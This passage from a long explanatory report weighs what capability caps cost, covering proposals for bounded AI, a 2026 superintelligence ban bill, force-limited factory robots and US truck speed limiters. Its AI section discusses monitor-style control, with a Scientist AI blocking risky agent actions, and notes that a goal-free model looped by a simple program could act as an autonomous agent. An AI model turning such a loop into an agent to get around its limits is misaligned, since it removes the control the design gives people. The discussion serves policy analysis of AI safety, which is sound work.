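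The model is too favorable to waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the delay settles the question. If ten years of research left people as uncertain as before, they would have borne the losses from the delay and would still face the same gamble. Aguirre would therefore spend heavily on safety research in the meantime, including methods for proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as a working off-switch. Waiting also preserves the option only if nobody else acts first, so the argument depends on the international agreement as much as the computation limits do.

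How much value a cap destroys also depends on the person. Aguirre writes that after a delay "almost everyone" will still get the rewards. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime of something that faster progress would have cured. A cap could take away most of what AI is worth to a patient who will die of an illness within a few years, but very little of what it is worth to a healthy child who can wait for decades.

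### Services, a scientist without goals, and controllable tools

Aguirre draws on other designs for bounded AI, including one that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler imagined a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. To design a hospital, one service might draw up plans, another check them for faults, and a third estimate the costs, while people choose between the results. Other services would develop new ones as needed. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, although none of them would have long-term goals of its own.

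In theory, this design gives up very little capability, but work can lose quality each time it passes from one service to the next. If each handover preserves 97% of the quality, ten handovers preserve about 74% (0.97¹⁰), whereas one agent that remembers the whole project might avoid most of that loss. Other services can also catch mistakes at each handover, so dividing the work could raise or lower quality overall. The industry has mostly built general models that take on whole projects, although the separate checker in Claude Code's auto mode resembles one of Drexler's services.

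Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has proposed building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty as probabilities, and neither is designed to pursue an outcome. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

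Such a system could help researchers form hypotheses, and it could also make agents safer. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. Agents might keep most of their value if false alarms were rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the system catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions it would block about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. Agents would lose a little value if somebody could clear each false alarm in seconds, but a lot if each one stopped a factory for an hour.

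The lack of goals may be hard to preserve. A user could ask the system for the best next step toward some aim, carry it out with a simple program, report the result and ask again. The loop would behave like an agent even though the model only answers questions. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One remedy he mentions is an AI that avoids questions about what to do, but those are among the most valuable questions users ask.

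Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, defends tool AI by arguing that control matters more than passivity. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that controllable AI would deliver almost everything people hope for from the technology. He also argued that the United States and China should each require companies to meet safety standards before releasing powerful systems. Each government would have a selfish reason to do so, because neither wants to lose control to a machine. Tegmark also commented on a draft of Aguirre's essay, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

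Under Tegmark's approach, the loss of value depends on how strict the standard is, and a standard that no agent could meet would amount to a ban on agents. Aguirre wants a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as regulators demand for aircraft, and hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide that reason. When he wrote, researchers could prove simple properties of fairly short programs. Proving that a program will shut down on command is much easier than proving that it will never harm anyone, since the second depends on everything outside the program.

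The four would treat an AI that ran a laboratory by itself for a month differently. Aguirre would require approval before anyone trained it. Drexler would divide the job among services and leave the main choices to people. Bengio would have a Scientist AI suggest the experiments, or check each one an agent wanted to run. Tegmark would allow the agent once its developer had shown that people could control it. Bengio's first option would be the slowest for this job, because people would have to carry out every step. Drexler's approach doesn't cap what the services can achieve together, so it may lose the least value, but it also does the least to limit AI's overall power. Aguirre's computation limits would restrict even Drexler's services, since each service's output counts toward the total until a person significantly changes it.

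### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a version of this view into a bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and leave other AI alone. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

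The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill appeared. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill itself covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill's wording leaves room for AI at about the human level, as Aguirre's proposal does.

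The pause has a much lower threshold. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, one hundredth of Aguirre's limit. Aguirre uses that figure only as the threshold for mandatory reporting. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause would stop work even on systems that need less computation than models that have been on sale for more than a year. Because it applies to development, the pause by itself would mainly prevent future improvements.

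The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this part could destroy far more value. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate such research and to hack into computers, another listed trait. The ban covers possessing and deploying a system as well as developing it, so if that description is right, the bill would prohibit the leading models now in use. Aguirre's scheme, by contrast, becomes strict only when several traits occur together. The bill would also rule out Drexler's services for developing new services, however limited each one was.

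The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and had not become law by early December. Several employees of leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

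The permanent ban also fits poorly with the argument for waiting. Aguirre's agency could raise the computation limits once it judged that safe, but only a later Congress could lift the bill's ban.

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Few customers use AI for that purpose, so the ban would affect a small share of today's tasks. But much of the future value of AI may depend on those tasks. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A ban could remove that acceleration and delay improvements in every other use of the models.

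## Force-limited robots beside people

Estimates of how much value a cap on AI would destroy depend heavily on guesses about systems that nobody has built. Measurements exist for factory robots, because engineers have long limited the speed and force of robot arms so that people can work next to them.

### Four ways to share a workspace

Factories traditionally kept people away from moving robots. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the technical specification known as ISO/TS 15066, describes four ways for a person and a robot to share a space instead:

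- **Safety-rated monitored stop.** The robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding.** A person leads the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops early enough that it never touches anyone while moving.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch a person while moving, as long as the contact stays below set limits on force and pressure.

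Most research focuses on distance monitoring and force limiting because they let the robot keep working by itself while someone is nearby. Distance monitoring caps the robot's speed only when a person approaches. Force limiting doesn't require sensors to detect people nearby, but without them the cap applies all the time.

### Where the force limits come from

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) describes two origins for the limits. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned much of the research.

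The pressure limits come from tests on 100 volunteers, which measured how much pressure on various parts of the body began to hurt. The limit for each spot is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. For the force limits, a research institute reviewed 180 publications and chose values below the mildest grade on a standard injury scale. A robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kg, but on the face with only 65 N.

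Both limits double for most body parts if the person is free to recoil. The literature suggested a factor of at least two and usually more, so DGUV considers doubling conservative enough. The limits for the skull and face do not double, and designers must generally lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot hit anyone's head.

These limits are much stricter than a rule against serious injury would be. The permitted speed rises in proportion to the permitted force, so the stricter limits also make the robot slower. ISO expected the values to change as the field developed.

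### From force to speed

ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. In a collision, the energy of the moving arm goes into compressing the spring:

½ × *μ* × *v*² = *F*² / (2*k*)

Here *v* is the speed of the arm relative to the person, *F* is the greatest force during the collision and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass *μ* combines the mass of the arm with that of the body part. Solving for *v* gives the highest permitted speed:

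*v* = *F* / √(*μ* × *k*)

The reduced mass is *μ* = 1 / (1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ), where *m*ₕ is the mass of the body part and *m*ᵣ is the mass of whatever the robot is carrying plus half the mass of its moving parts.

Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding*, calculated the permitted speed for a robot that might hit a person's shoulder. The standard's values are 420 N for a free impact, a stiffness of 35,000 N per metre and a mass of 40 kg. Their robot, a Yaskawa HC10DT, has 58 kg of moving parts and was carrying about 6 kg, so *m*ᵣ is 35 kg and *μ* is 18.7 kg. The permitted speed is therefore 420 / √(18.7 × 35,000), or 0.52 m/s, about the speed of a slow walk.

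A trapped shoulder cannot recoil. Engineers usually adapt the formula to this case by treating the person's mass as infinite, so that *μ* equals *m*ᵣ, and by using the lower limit of 210 N. Applying both versions to three arms shows how much weight matters:

| Arm | *m*ᵣ | Shoulder free to recoil | Shoulder trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA iiwa, 23.9 kg, no load | 12 kg | 0.74 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Yaskawa HC10DT with 6 kg load | 35 kg | 0.52 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
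| Invented arm with 200 kg of moving parts | 100 kg | 0.42 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

Where an arm could trap a body part, making the arm four times as heavy halves its permitted speed. Extra weight matters less when the person can recoil, because the reduced mass *μ* can never exceed the mass of the body part. Manufacturers can therefore lose less speed to the cap by building lighter arms, but a light arm cannot lift much. DGUV advises against force limiting for large, angular or heavy workpieces, so for those jobs the cap removes all of a force-limited robot's value, whatever its speed.

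### When the formula is wrong

The formula leaves out how quickly a robot detects a collision, how it reacts, and how impact force varies across its workspace. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that this force varied by more than 100%, and was lower farther from the base and higher up. A single speed limit for the whole workspace can therefore be needlessly slow in one place and dangerous in another.

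Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the formula on four commercial robots. For each robot, they calculated the speed that should produce a force of 280 N on a hand that cannot recoil, and then measured the actual force. The Techman TM5 hit with 427 N near the centre of its workspace and 292 N farther out. For impacts to the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, so it required the robot to move more slowly than necessary.

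The specification's definitions of contact caused an even larger discrepancy. Many modern robots pull back at once after a collision, so they may pin a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. The speed limit for a UR10e arm is 1.25 m/s if an engineer treats this as a free impact because it is short, but 0.28 m/s if the engineer treats the hand as immovable. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the faster speed because they expected it to produce more than 500 N, the most their measuring device could withstand. The stricter reading cuts the arm's permitted speed by more than three quarters, but the looser one would defeat the purpose of the cap.

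Measuring the forces directly avoids the formula's errors but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take about 5.2 hours, and the factory must repeat the measurements whenever it changes the robot's workplace. The lost time hardly matters if that happens once a year, but weekly changes would take up about 13% of a 40-hour week, in addition to the time lost by running the robot more slowly. That would be a serious loss for small manufacturers, who buy these robots largely because they can move them quickly between jobs.

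### How much output the cap removes

The table below shows how much output is lost to these speed limits, calculated with the task-time formula. It assumes simple handling work in which the arm moves for 45% of the cycle, and uses speeds that engineers have reported for three robots.

| Robot | Full speed | Force-limited speed | Output lost if the cap always binds | Output lost if it binds a quarter of the time |
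|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB YuMi | already within the limits | no reduction | 0% | 0% |
| KUKA iiwa | 1 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 38% | 13% |
| Universal Robots UR5 | 1 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 57% | 25% |

The UR5 would lose more than half its output if it always ran at the force-limited speed, so by that measure a cap can destroy most of its value. The YuMi loses no output because its full speed already complies with the limit. Its makers have in effect built the cap into the design, which restricts what the robot can do rather than how fast it does it.

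The last column shows why so much research aims to make the cap take effect less often. In the experiment by Svarny and colleagues, a KUKA iiwa repeatedly moved objects while a person occasionally reached in to replace one. The researchers timed 20 runs under each of five safety rules. The crudest rules measured distance from the robot's base, so they had to allow for the arm's full reach and stop it when a person was still about two metres away. Under the best rule, a camera tracked individual body parts, and the arm slowed to 0.42 m/s when any of them came near and stopped only for the head.

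Most of the required distance comes from how fast people walk. The arm needed 0.53 seconds to react and stop, and at the standard's walking speed of 1.6 m/s a person covers 0.85 m in that time. The arm would travel another 0.32 m, for a total of 1.17 m. A robot with the same top speed but faster braking can therefore work closer to people at full speed.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) attributes many needless stops to software that assumes people always move at one constant speed. It reports tests of two alternatives on a UR10e robot arm. The better one mostly slowed the arm along its planned path instead of swerving around the person.

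### Combining distance and force limits

Distance monitoring is wasteful at close range, because the arm must stand almost still beside someone it could safely touch. Force limiting is wasteful at long range, because the arm moves slowly even when nobody could reach it. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, proposed a rule that avoids both problems. The robot may approach a person quickly as long as it can brake to a safe contact speed before reaching them:

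*v* ≤ *d*/*T* + *v*_c

In this formula, *d* is the distance to the person, *T* is the time the robot needs to stop and *v*_c is the permitted speed at contact. The example is a robot arm with an effective mass of 14 kg that stops in half a second and might trap a person's upper arm. The upper arm has a force limit of 150 N and a stiffness of 30,000 N per metre, so *v*_c is 0.23 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Force limiting only | Distance monitoring only | Combined |
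|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 0.23 m/s | 0 | 0.23 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.23 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 50 cm | 0.23 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.23 m/s |

The combined rule always permits at least as much speed as either rule alone. Lucci and colleagues had a YuMi robot and a person make repetitive movements in front of each other. When the robot was moving toward the person, its average speed was 20% higher under the combined rule than under distance monitoring, and 460% higher than under force limiting.

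The second figure is much larger than the actual benefit for this robot. The YuMi already meets the real force limits at full speed, so the researchers had to cut them to a tenth before the cap slowed it at all. They also measured the robot's speed toward a person less than 40 cm away, not the time it took to finish a job. The comparison with distance monitoring is more informative, but 20% more speed over part of the movement would raise output by less than 20%.

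Manzardo and Vidoni (2025), in *On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting*, did estimate cycle times. They noticed that the combined rule allows for the time the robot needs to stop completely, although it only has to slow to the contact speed. Their version calculates the shorter braking time at every moment. They simulated a UR5e arm doing five rounds of pick-and-place while a moving point stood in for a person:

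| Time per round without interruptions | Person's movement | Original combined rule | Shorter braking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | fast | 12.2 s | 10.0 s |
| 10 s | slow | 11.8 s | 10.8 s |
| 20 s | fast | 23.8 s | 23.4 s |
| 20 s | slow | 24.4 s | 24.2 s |

The original rule reduced output by 15% to 18%. The new version eliminated the loss in one case but barely reduced it when the robot was moving slowly, probably because a slow arm needs little braking. A single moving point stood in for the person. Real people have two arms and move unpredictably, so losses in a real factory might be larger. Still, both versions kept more than four fifths of the output with the point constantly moving around the workspace.

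The Pohang soldering robot lost a similar amount, about 8% of its output under its normal rules and 19% under the cruder stopping rule. These figures come from different tasks, and mostly from simulations or laboratories, but they suggest that a cap that responds to people's positions typically reduces output by a fifth or less. A permanent cap on the same kind of arm can cut output by more than half.

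Average losses also leave out the effect of uncertainty. According to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), safety stops are a major reason cycle times are hard to predict, since the slowdowns depend on where people stand. Schneider and colleagues add that a manufacturer usually learns the permitted speed only after building most of the installation, long after it had to decide whether the robot would pay for itself. Some buyers may therefore reject a robot that would have been profitable.

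### Padding the arm and changing the job

Thin padding can make a big difference, but only in the right place. Schneider and colleagues, most of whom worked for Yaskawa, hung a 40 kg weight from a crane to represent a shoulder and had the HC10DT hit it with four parts of its arm. They raised the speed in steps of 10 mm/s until the impact exceeded a force or pressure limit.

A hard edge on the robot's large elbow cap exceeded the pressure limit at 70 mm/s, so the highest safe speed was 60 mm/s. Covering the edge with 5 mm of neoprene raised the safe speed to 720 mm/s, and a thick foam profile raised it to 770 mm/s. Padding spreads the force over a larger area, which lowers the pressure. It brought no clear improvement on the other three parts of the arm, which were already rounded. The safe speed for the small elbow cap was about 900 mm/s with or without padding.

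Suppose the arm could otherwise move at 1 m/s and did the same handling work as in the earlier example. Limited to 60 mm/s, it would produce about 12% of its normal output. Almost all of that loss would come from one badly shaped part, and adding the neoprene would cheaply raise output to 85% of normal without weakening the protection. This result applies to a free impact with a shoulder, but a robot that could trap someone's hand would have to move more slowly.

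The formula would not have revealed the problem, because it gives a limit of 415 mm/s for the bare edge, about seven times the safe speed. For the small elbow cap, it gives a force-based speed limit of 519 mm/s, well below the 900 mm/s that the robot reached safely.

Padding also works differently when a body part is trapped. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, whose research team included two people from the skin's manufacturer, found that an inactive skin reduced peak force by about 40% in free impacts but by only about 7% when a UR10e hit something that could not recoil. The robot's response mattered much more. The force fell by 10% when the skin triggered the recommended protective stop and by 56% when it triggered the emergency stop. The emergency stop suits jobs in which collisions are rare.

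A factory can also rearrange the work instead of changing the arm. A scheduler can send the robot to the far side of the table while the person is busy on the near side, so the cap limits it less often. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that learns from production data which situations slow the robot down and plans around them. Rescheduling works only if the tasks can be done in more than one order.

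The oldest option is to fence off the robot and run it at full speed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) concludes that fast applications will often do better with a fence or distance monitoring than with force limiting. The best choice depends largely on how often people need to enter. Suppose a fenced robot must stop for one minute at each visit, while a force-limited one keeps running but produces 25% less per minute of running. With a visit every ten minutes, the fenced robot loses 10% of its time and produces more overall. The two break even at one visit every four minutes, and the force-limited robot produces more if visits are more frequent than that.

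### Jobs that had no robot before

All these losses are measured against a faster robot, but for many jobs the realistic alternative is no robot. ISO points out that keeping people away from moving robots often made it impossible to automate work that needs human intervention. Even a slow arm may be a gain for such jobs.

Removing the fence also saves space. Electronics360 reports that it cuts floor area by up to 40%, but does not name the studies behind that figure. Distance monitoring saves less space because the robot needs a clear zone to keep running at full speed, so a crowded workshop might prefer a slower force-limited arm that fits between two existing machines.

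The gain is largest where the job needs a person nearby and the robot's speed has little effect on output. A robot that loads a lathe may spend most of its time waiting for the lathe. If cutting takes five minutes and loading takes 20 seconds, an arm that loads at half speed lengthens the cycle from 320 to 340 seconds and reduces output by about 6%. On a packing line where the arm never waits, the same cap could halve output, and the factory would have good reason to fence off the arm and run it at full speed.

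### The 2025 revision and actual use

In 2025 ISO revised its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, and moved the rules of ISO/TS 15066 into its second part, which covers complete robot installations. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* argues that this makes the rules easier to follow and treats collaborative work as a normal part of robotics. It also advises continuing to use distance monitoring or a fence for fast applications, which suggests that force limiting still restricts speed under the revised standard.

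A robot's safety beside people depends on the application as well as the arm. A force-limited arm that may be safe to touch when holding a soft gripper is unsafe when holding a knife. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that even a blunt tool can reduce the permitted force, and therefore the speed, because it may touch a smaller area of skin.

This makes it harder to tell how many robots work beside people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, but does not give a separate figure for collaborative models. Even an exact sales share would not show how many work beside people, because a factory can buy a force-limited arm for its easy programming and then run it where nobody goes. Data on how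 often people and robots share a space are scarce, so the laboratory results are much better evidence of how much is lost when the cap limits a robot than of how often that happens in practice.

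## Speed limiters in trucks and cars

A factory that slows its own robot bears most of the loss itself. A truck with a speed limiter shares the road with faster vehicles and competes for loads with faster trucks, so the loss from its cap depends partly on which other vehicles are capped.

### How a limiter works

Most heavy trucks sold in the United States since about 1999 have an engine control unit, a computer that controls the fuel supply. It calculates the truck's speed from how fast the engine is turning, and at the set limit it withholds the extra fuel the truck would need to go faster. Since the unit is already there, switching on the limiter costs almost nothing, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2016). In that document, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration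 proposed requiring limiters on new vehicles over 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes).

A speed limiter sets a hard limit on how fast the engine can drive a vehicle, but the vehicle can still go faster downhill. In January 2008 a coach with a limiter set to 72 mph crashed at Mexican Hat, Utah, killing nine passengers. Investigators estimated that it was going 88 mph on the descent.

The unit also needs the correct tyre size and gear ratios to work out the speed. If its settings described tyres 8% smaller than the real ones, a truck with a 65 mph limiter could travel at almost 71 mph.

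### What five miles per hour costs

A 500-mile trip takes 7 hours 9 minutes at a steady 70 mph and 7 hours 42 minutes at 65 mph. The slower trip takes 33 minutes, or 7.7%, longer.

Most real trips lose less than that. If traffic, hills or lower speed limits keep the truck below 65 mph for half the distance, the limiter adds only about 16 minutes. Loading and unloading also make the delay a smaller share of the working day. With two hours of dock work, the full 33 minutes adds 6% to the working time.

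Rest rules can make the delay far longer. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off. A 750-mile trip takes 10.7 hours at 70 mph, so it fits into one shift. At 65 mph the driver reaches the 11-hour limit 35 miles from the destination and arrives almost 11 hours later than at 70 mph. Two drivers taking turns could avoid the stop, but an independent driver usually works alone.

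But driving slower saves fuel. The technology council of the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents many large fleets, told the agencies that each extra mile per hour lowers fuel economy by about 0.1 miles per gallon. If a truck gets 6 miles per gallon at 70 mph and 6.5 at 65 mph, driving 500 miles at the lower speed saves 6.4 gallons, or about $26 at $4 a gallon. The trip takes 33 minutes longer, and that time is worth about $12 at the 32 cents a mile the agencies assumed for driver pay. The truck's owner may therefore save money overall, unless the truck could have earned more by finishing half an hour earlier.

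But the driver often doesn't own the truck, and many American drivers are paid by the mile. At 32 cents a mile, a driver makes $22.40 an hour at 70 mph and $20.80 at 65 mph. The fleet keeps the fuel savings while the driver loses 7% of hourly pay. Owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, get both the savings and the loss.

### Crashes with and without limiters

*Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012) compared crash records from 14 American fleets that used limiters and six that did not. The records covered 15,866 crashes from 2007 to 2009, over about 138,000 truck-years (one truck-year is one truck in service for one year).

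Reviewers who did not know which fleets had limiters classed a crash as "limiter-relevant" if a limiter might have prevented it or made it less severe. These crashes had to happen on a highway with a speed limit of at least 60 mph, and typically involved a truck hitting the vehicle ahead or leaving the road. The reviewers excluded crashes caused by ice, burst tyres or sleeping drivers. About 15% of all the crashes qualified.

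| Crashes per 100 trucks per year | With limiters | Without limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter-relevant, all trucks pooled | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Limiter-relevant, average across fleets and years | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes, all trucks pooled | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| All crashes, average across fleets and years | 11.2 | 9.1 |

The pooled figures exaggerate the difference, because one fleet had 486 of the 636 limiter-relevant crashes among trucks without limiters. Excluding that fleet lowers the pooled rate from 5.0 to about 2.3. The averages are more reliable. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between fleets, the rate without limiters was 1.94 times the rate with them. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 3.49, so the true difference could be anything from slight to very large.

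Hanowski and colleagues argue that the limiters caused the difference. They reason that if the fleets with limiters were simply better run, they should have had fewer crashes of every kind, yet the average overall rates did not differ significantly. But a difference in routes could produce the same pattern. All six fleets without limiters had average trips of at least 500 miles, compared with six of the 14 fleets with limiters. Trucks that spend more time on highways will have more highway crashes even if they have no more crashes in total, and the researchers had no mileage data to correct for this. Among the fleets with limiters, lower settings were also not associated with fewer relevant crashes, although most settings were so close together that an effect would have been hard to detect.

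Schneider National, a large trucking company, told the agencies that vehicles without limiters drove 17% of its miles but had 40% of its serious collisions. That is 3.3 times as many per mile as its vehicles with limiters. Schneider was campaigning for compulsory limiters at the time, and the two groups of vehicles may have had different drivers and routes.

### The estimates in the 2016 proposal

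NHTSA and FMCSA based their own estimates on ten years of crash data rather than on the fleet study. They assumed that limiters would not change the number of crashes, and calculated how much less often those crashes would be fatal at lower speeds. A truck has 14% less kinetic energy at 65 mph than at 70 mph and needs less distance to stop.

The agencies considered three possible settings, with these annual effects in 2013 dollars:

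| Set speed | Lives saved | Fuel and emissions savings | Cost, mainly of slower deliveries | Benefits minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 162–498 | $848 million | $1,561 million | $1.1–5.0 billion |
| 65 mph | 63–214 | $848 million | $523 million | $1.0–2.8 billion |
| 68 mph | 27–96 | $376 million | $209 million | $0.5–1.3 billion |

The range from $209 million to $1.56 billion a year is a cost, though news reports have described it as both a cost and a saving. The agencies called the same figures "costs" again in 2025, when they withdrew the proposal. The confusion may come from a separate figure, the fuel savings of more than $1 billion a year that the U.S. Department of Transportation advertised in *U.S. DOT Proposes Speed Limiters for Large Commercial Vehicles* (2016).

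The proposal also claimed that fuel savings alone would outweigh the costs. That holds at 65 and 68 mph but not at 60 mph, where the cost is almost twice the saving. Lowering the setting from 65 to 60 mph would triple the cost, because the cap would limit more trucks and slow each of them more. The agencies assumed that the lower setting would save no extra fuel, and they had less confidence in their estimate of the lives it would save.

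Even the highest of these costs is small relative to the size of the industry. Heavy trucks drove about 112 billion miles a year on interstate highways, so the 65 mph setting would cost roughly half a cent per mile and the 60 mph setting about 1.4 cents. Driver pay alone was about 32 cents per mile.

### Fleets, independents and safety groups

The ATA asked for mandatory 68 mph limiters in 2006. So did the campaign group Road Safe America, together with nine trucking companies including Schneider and J.B. Hunt. The ATA argued that savings on fuel, crashes and equipment would make up for slower deliveries. Its support later became more guarded. FleetOwner's *DOT announces speed limiter proposal; mph setting open for debate* quotes the ATA's president as saying, in response to the 2016 proposal, that technology must have "proven benefits".

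Three surveys found that 60% to 63% of fleets already used speed limiters, and Hanowski and colleagues put the share at 75% to 80%. These fleets typically set their limiters between 62 and 70 mph, so a 68 mph rule would barely have affected most of them and would mainly have slowed their competitors.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents those competitors, accused the large companies of wanting limiters on every truck so that they would no longer have to compete for drivers with firms that allowed higher speeds. The agencies' own analysis gives this complaint some support. A small company driving at 75 mph, where that was legal, could sometimes deliver a day earlier than a fleet with limiters. The agencies expected large companies to take over some of the small companies' freight once everyone had limiters, using spare trucks and drivers.

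The agencies estimated that a 65 mph limiter would cost owner-operators about $50 million a year, or less than 1% of their $10.8 billion in labour income. The loss would fall unevenly. The limiter would not have affected a driver obeying California's 55 mph truck speed limit, but it would have slowed a driver crossing Texas at 75 mph by 10 mph. If a tenth of the owner-operators bore the whole loss, they would lose about 5% of their labour income.

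A speed cap on all trucks would remove some positional value, which is the advantage of having faster trucks than rivals. It would also remove some real value, because customers of fast trucks would no longer get their goods a day earlier.

OOIDA also disputed the need for a rule. The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of NHTSA and FMCSA's Speed Limiting Devices NPRM* (2022) cites a 1991 study in which NHTSA found that most speeding trucks exceeded the limit only slightly. NHTSA concluded at the time that too few crashes involved high speeds to justify compulsory limiters. In 2016 the agency considered this conclusion out of date, because Congress had abolished the national speed limit in 1995 and 35 states now allowed trucks to exceed 65 mph.

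Safety groups emphasised the danger to people outside the truck. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety pointed out that large trucks need 20% to 40% more distance to brake than cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) argued that limiters would work where police lacked the resources to enforce speed limits. The agencies described the problem as an externality, because trucking companies benefit from speed while others bear part of the harm.

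### When fast and slow vehicles share a road

In 2016, individual drivers most often objected that slower trucks would make the roads more dangerous, because faster cars would run into them from behind or take risks to pass them.

Limiters can also make overtaking very slow. If a truck had to gain 250 feet to pass another truck going 64 mph, it would take 28 seconds and about half a mile at 70 mph. With a 65 mph limiter, it would take almost three minutes and three miles, with cars queuing behind it. NHTSA and FMCSA did not include the delay to those cars in the cost estimates.

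The evidence on crashes is mixed. Studies from Virginia and Idaho found no consistent safety effect when states gave trucks a lower speed limit than cars. Other studies found that vehicles travelling much faster or slower than average were more likely to crash, but their findings differed on how large the difference had to be. J.B. Hunt accepted that the difference in speed between trucks and cars might be a hazard, but considered speeding trucks a greater one. Giving cars the same cap as trucks would largely remove the difference, but would limit many more people's speed.

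### Why the United States withdrew the proposal

In May 2022, FMCSA announced that it would try again to introduce a speed-limiter rule for trucks that already had suitable engine computers. Of the 15,638 public comments, more than 15,000 opposed it and about 300 supported it. People choose whether to comment, so these figures indicate how strongly opponents felt but don't measure how the public was divided.

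The agencies abandoned both plans in July 2025. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) gives eight reasons, many of which concern missing data. The agencies could not estimate how many crashes limiters would prevent, or how many limiters would cause by creating speed differences between vehicles. They also did not know how much other road users would lose, which industries would suffer most from late deliveries, or whether companies would put more trucks on the road to move the same goods.

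Another reason was newer technology such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent. It could prevent some of the crashes that the agencies had counted toward the benefit of limiters, which would reduce that benefit and leave the cost unchanged. But fewer than half of new heavy trucks had such braking in 2020, and a truck that cannot stop in time still hits harder if it starts braking at 75 mph rather than 65 mph.

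The remaining reasons were mainly legal and political. All three proposed settings were below the speed limit on rural interstates in more than half the states, so the rule would in effect have overridden those states' limits. The agencies also thought the rule might conflict with the 1995 law that abolished the national speed limit, and they cited the Trump administration's orders to cut regulation.

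In 2016 the agencies expected limiters to bring a net benefit even on their lowest estimate, though they already knew about many of the gaps in the evidence. Nine years later they withdrew the proposal because they considered the same evidence too uncertain to support a rule. They did not conclude that the costs of limiters would exceed the benefits. Companies may still limit their own trucks, and many do, so speed caps still apply mainly to companies that chose them.

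### Compulsory limiters in the European Union

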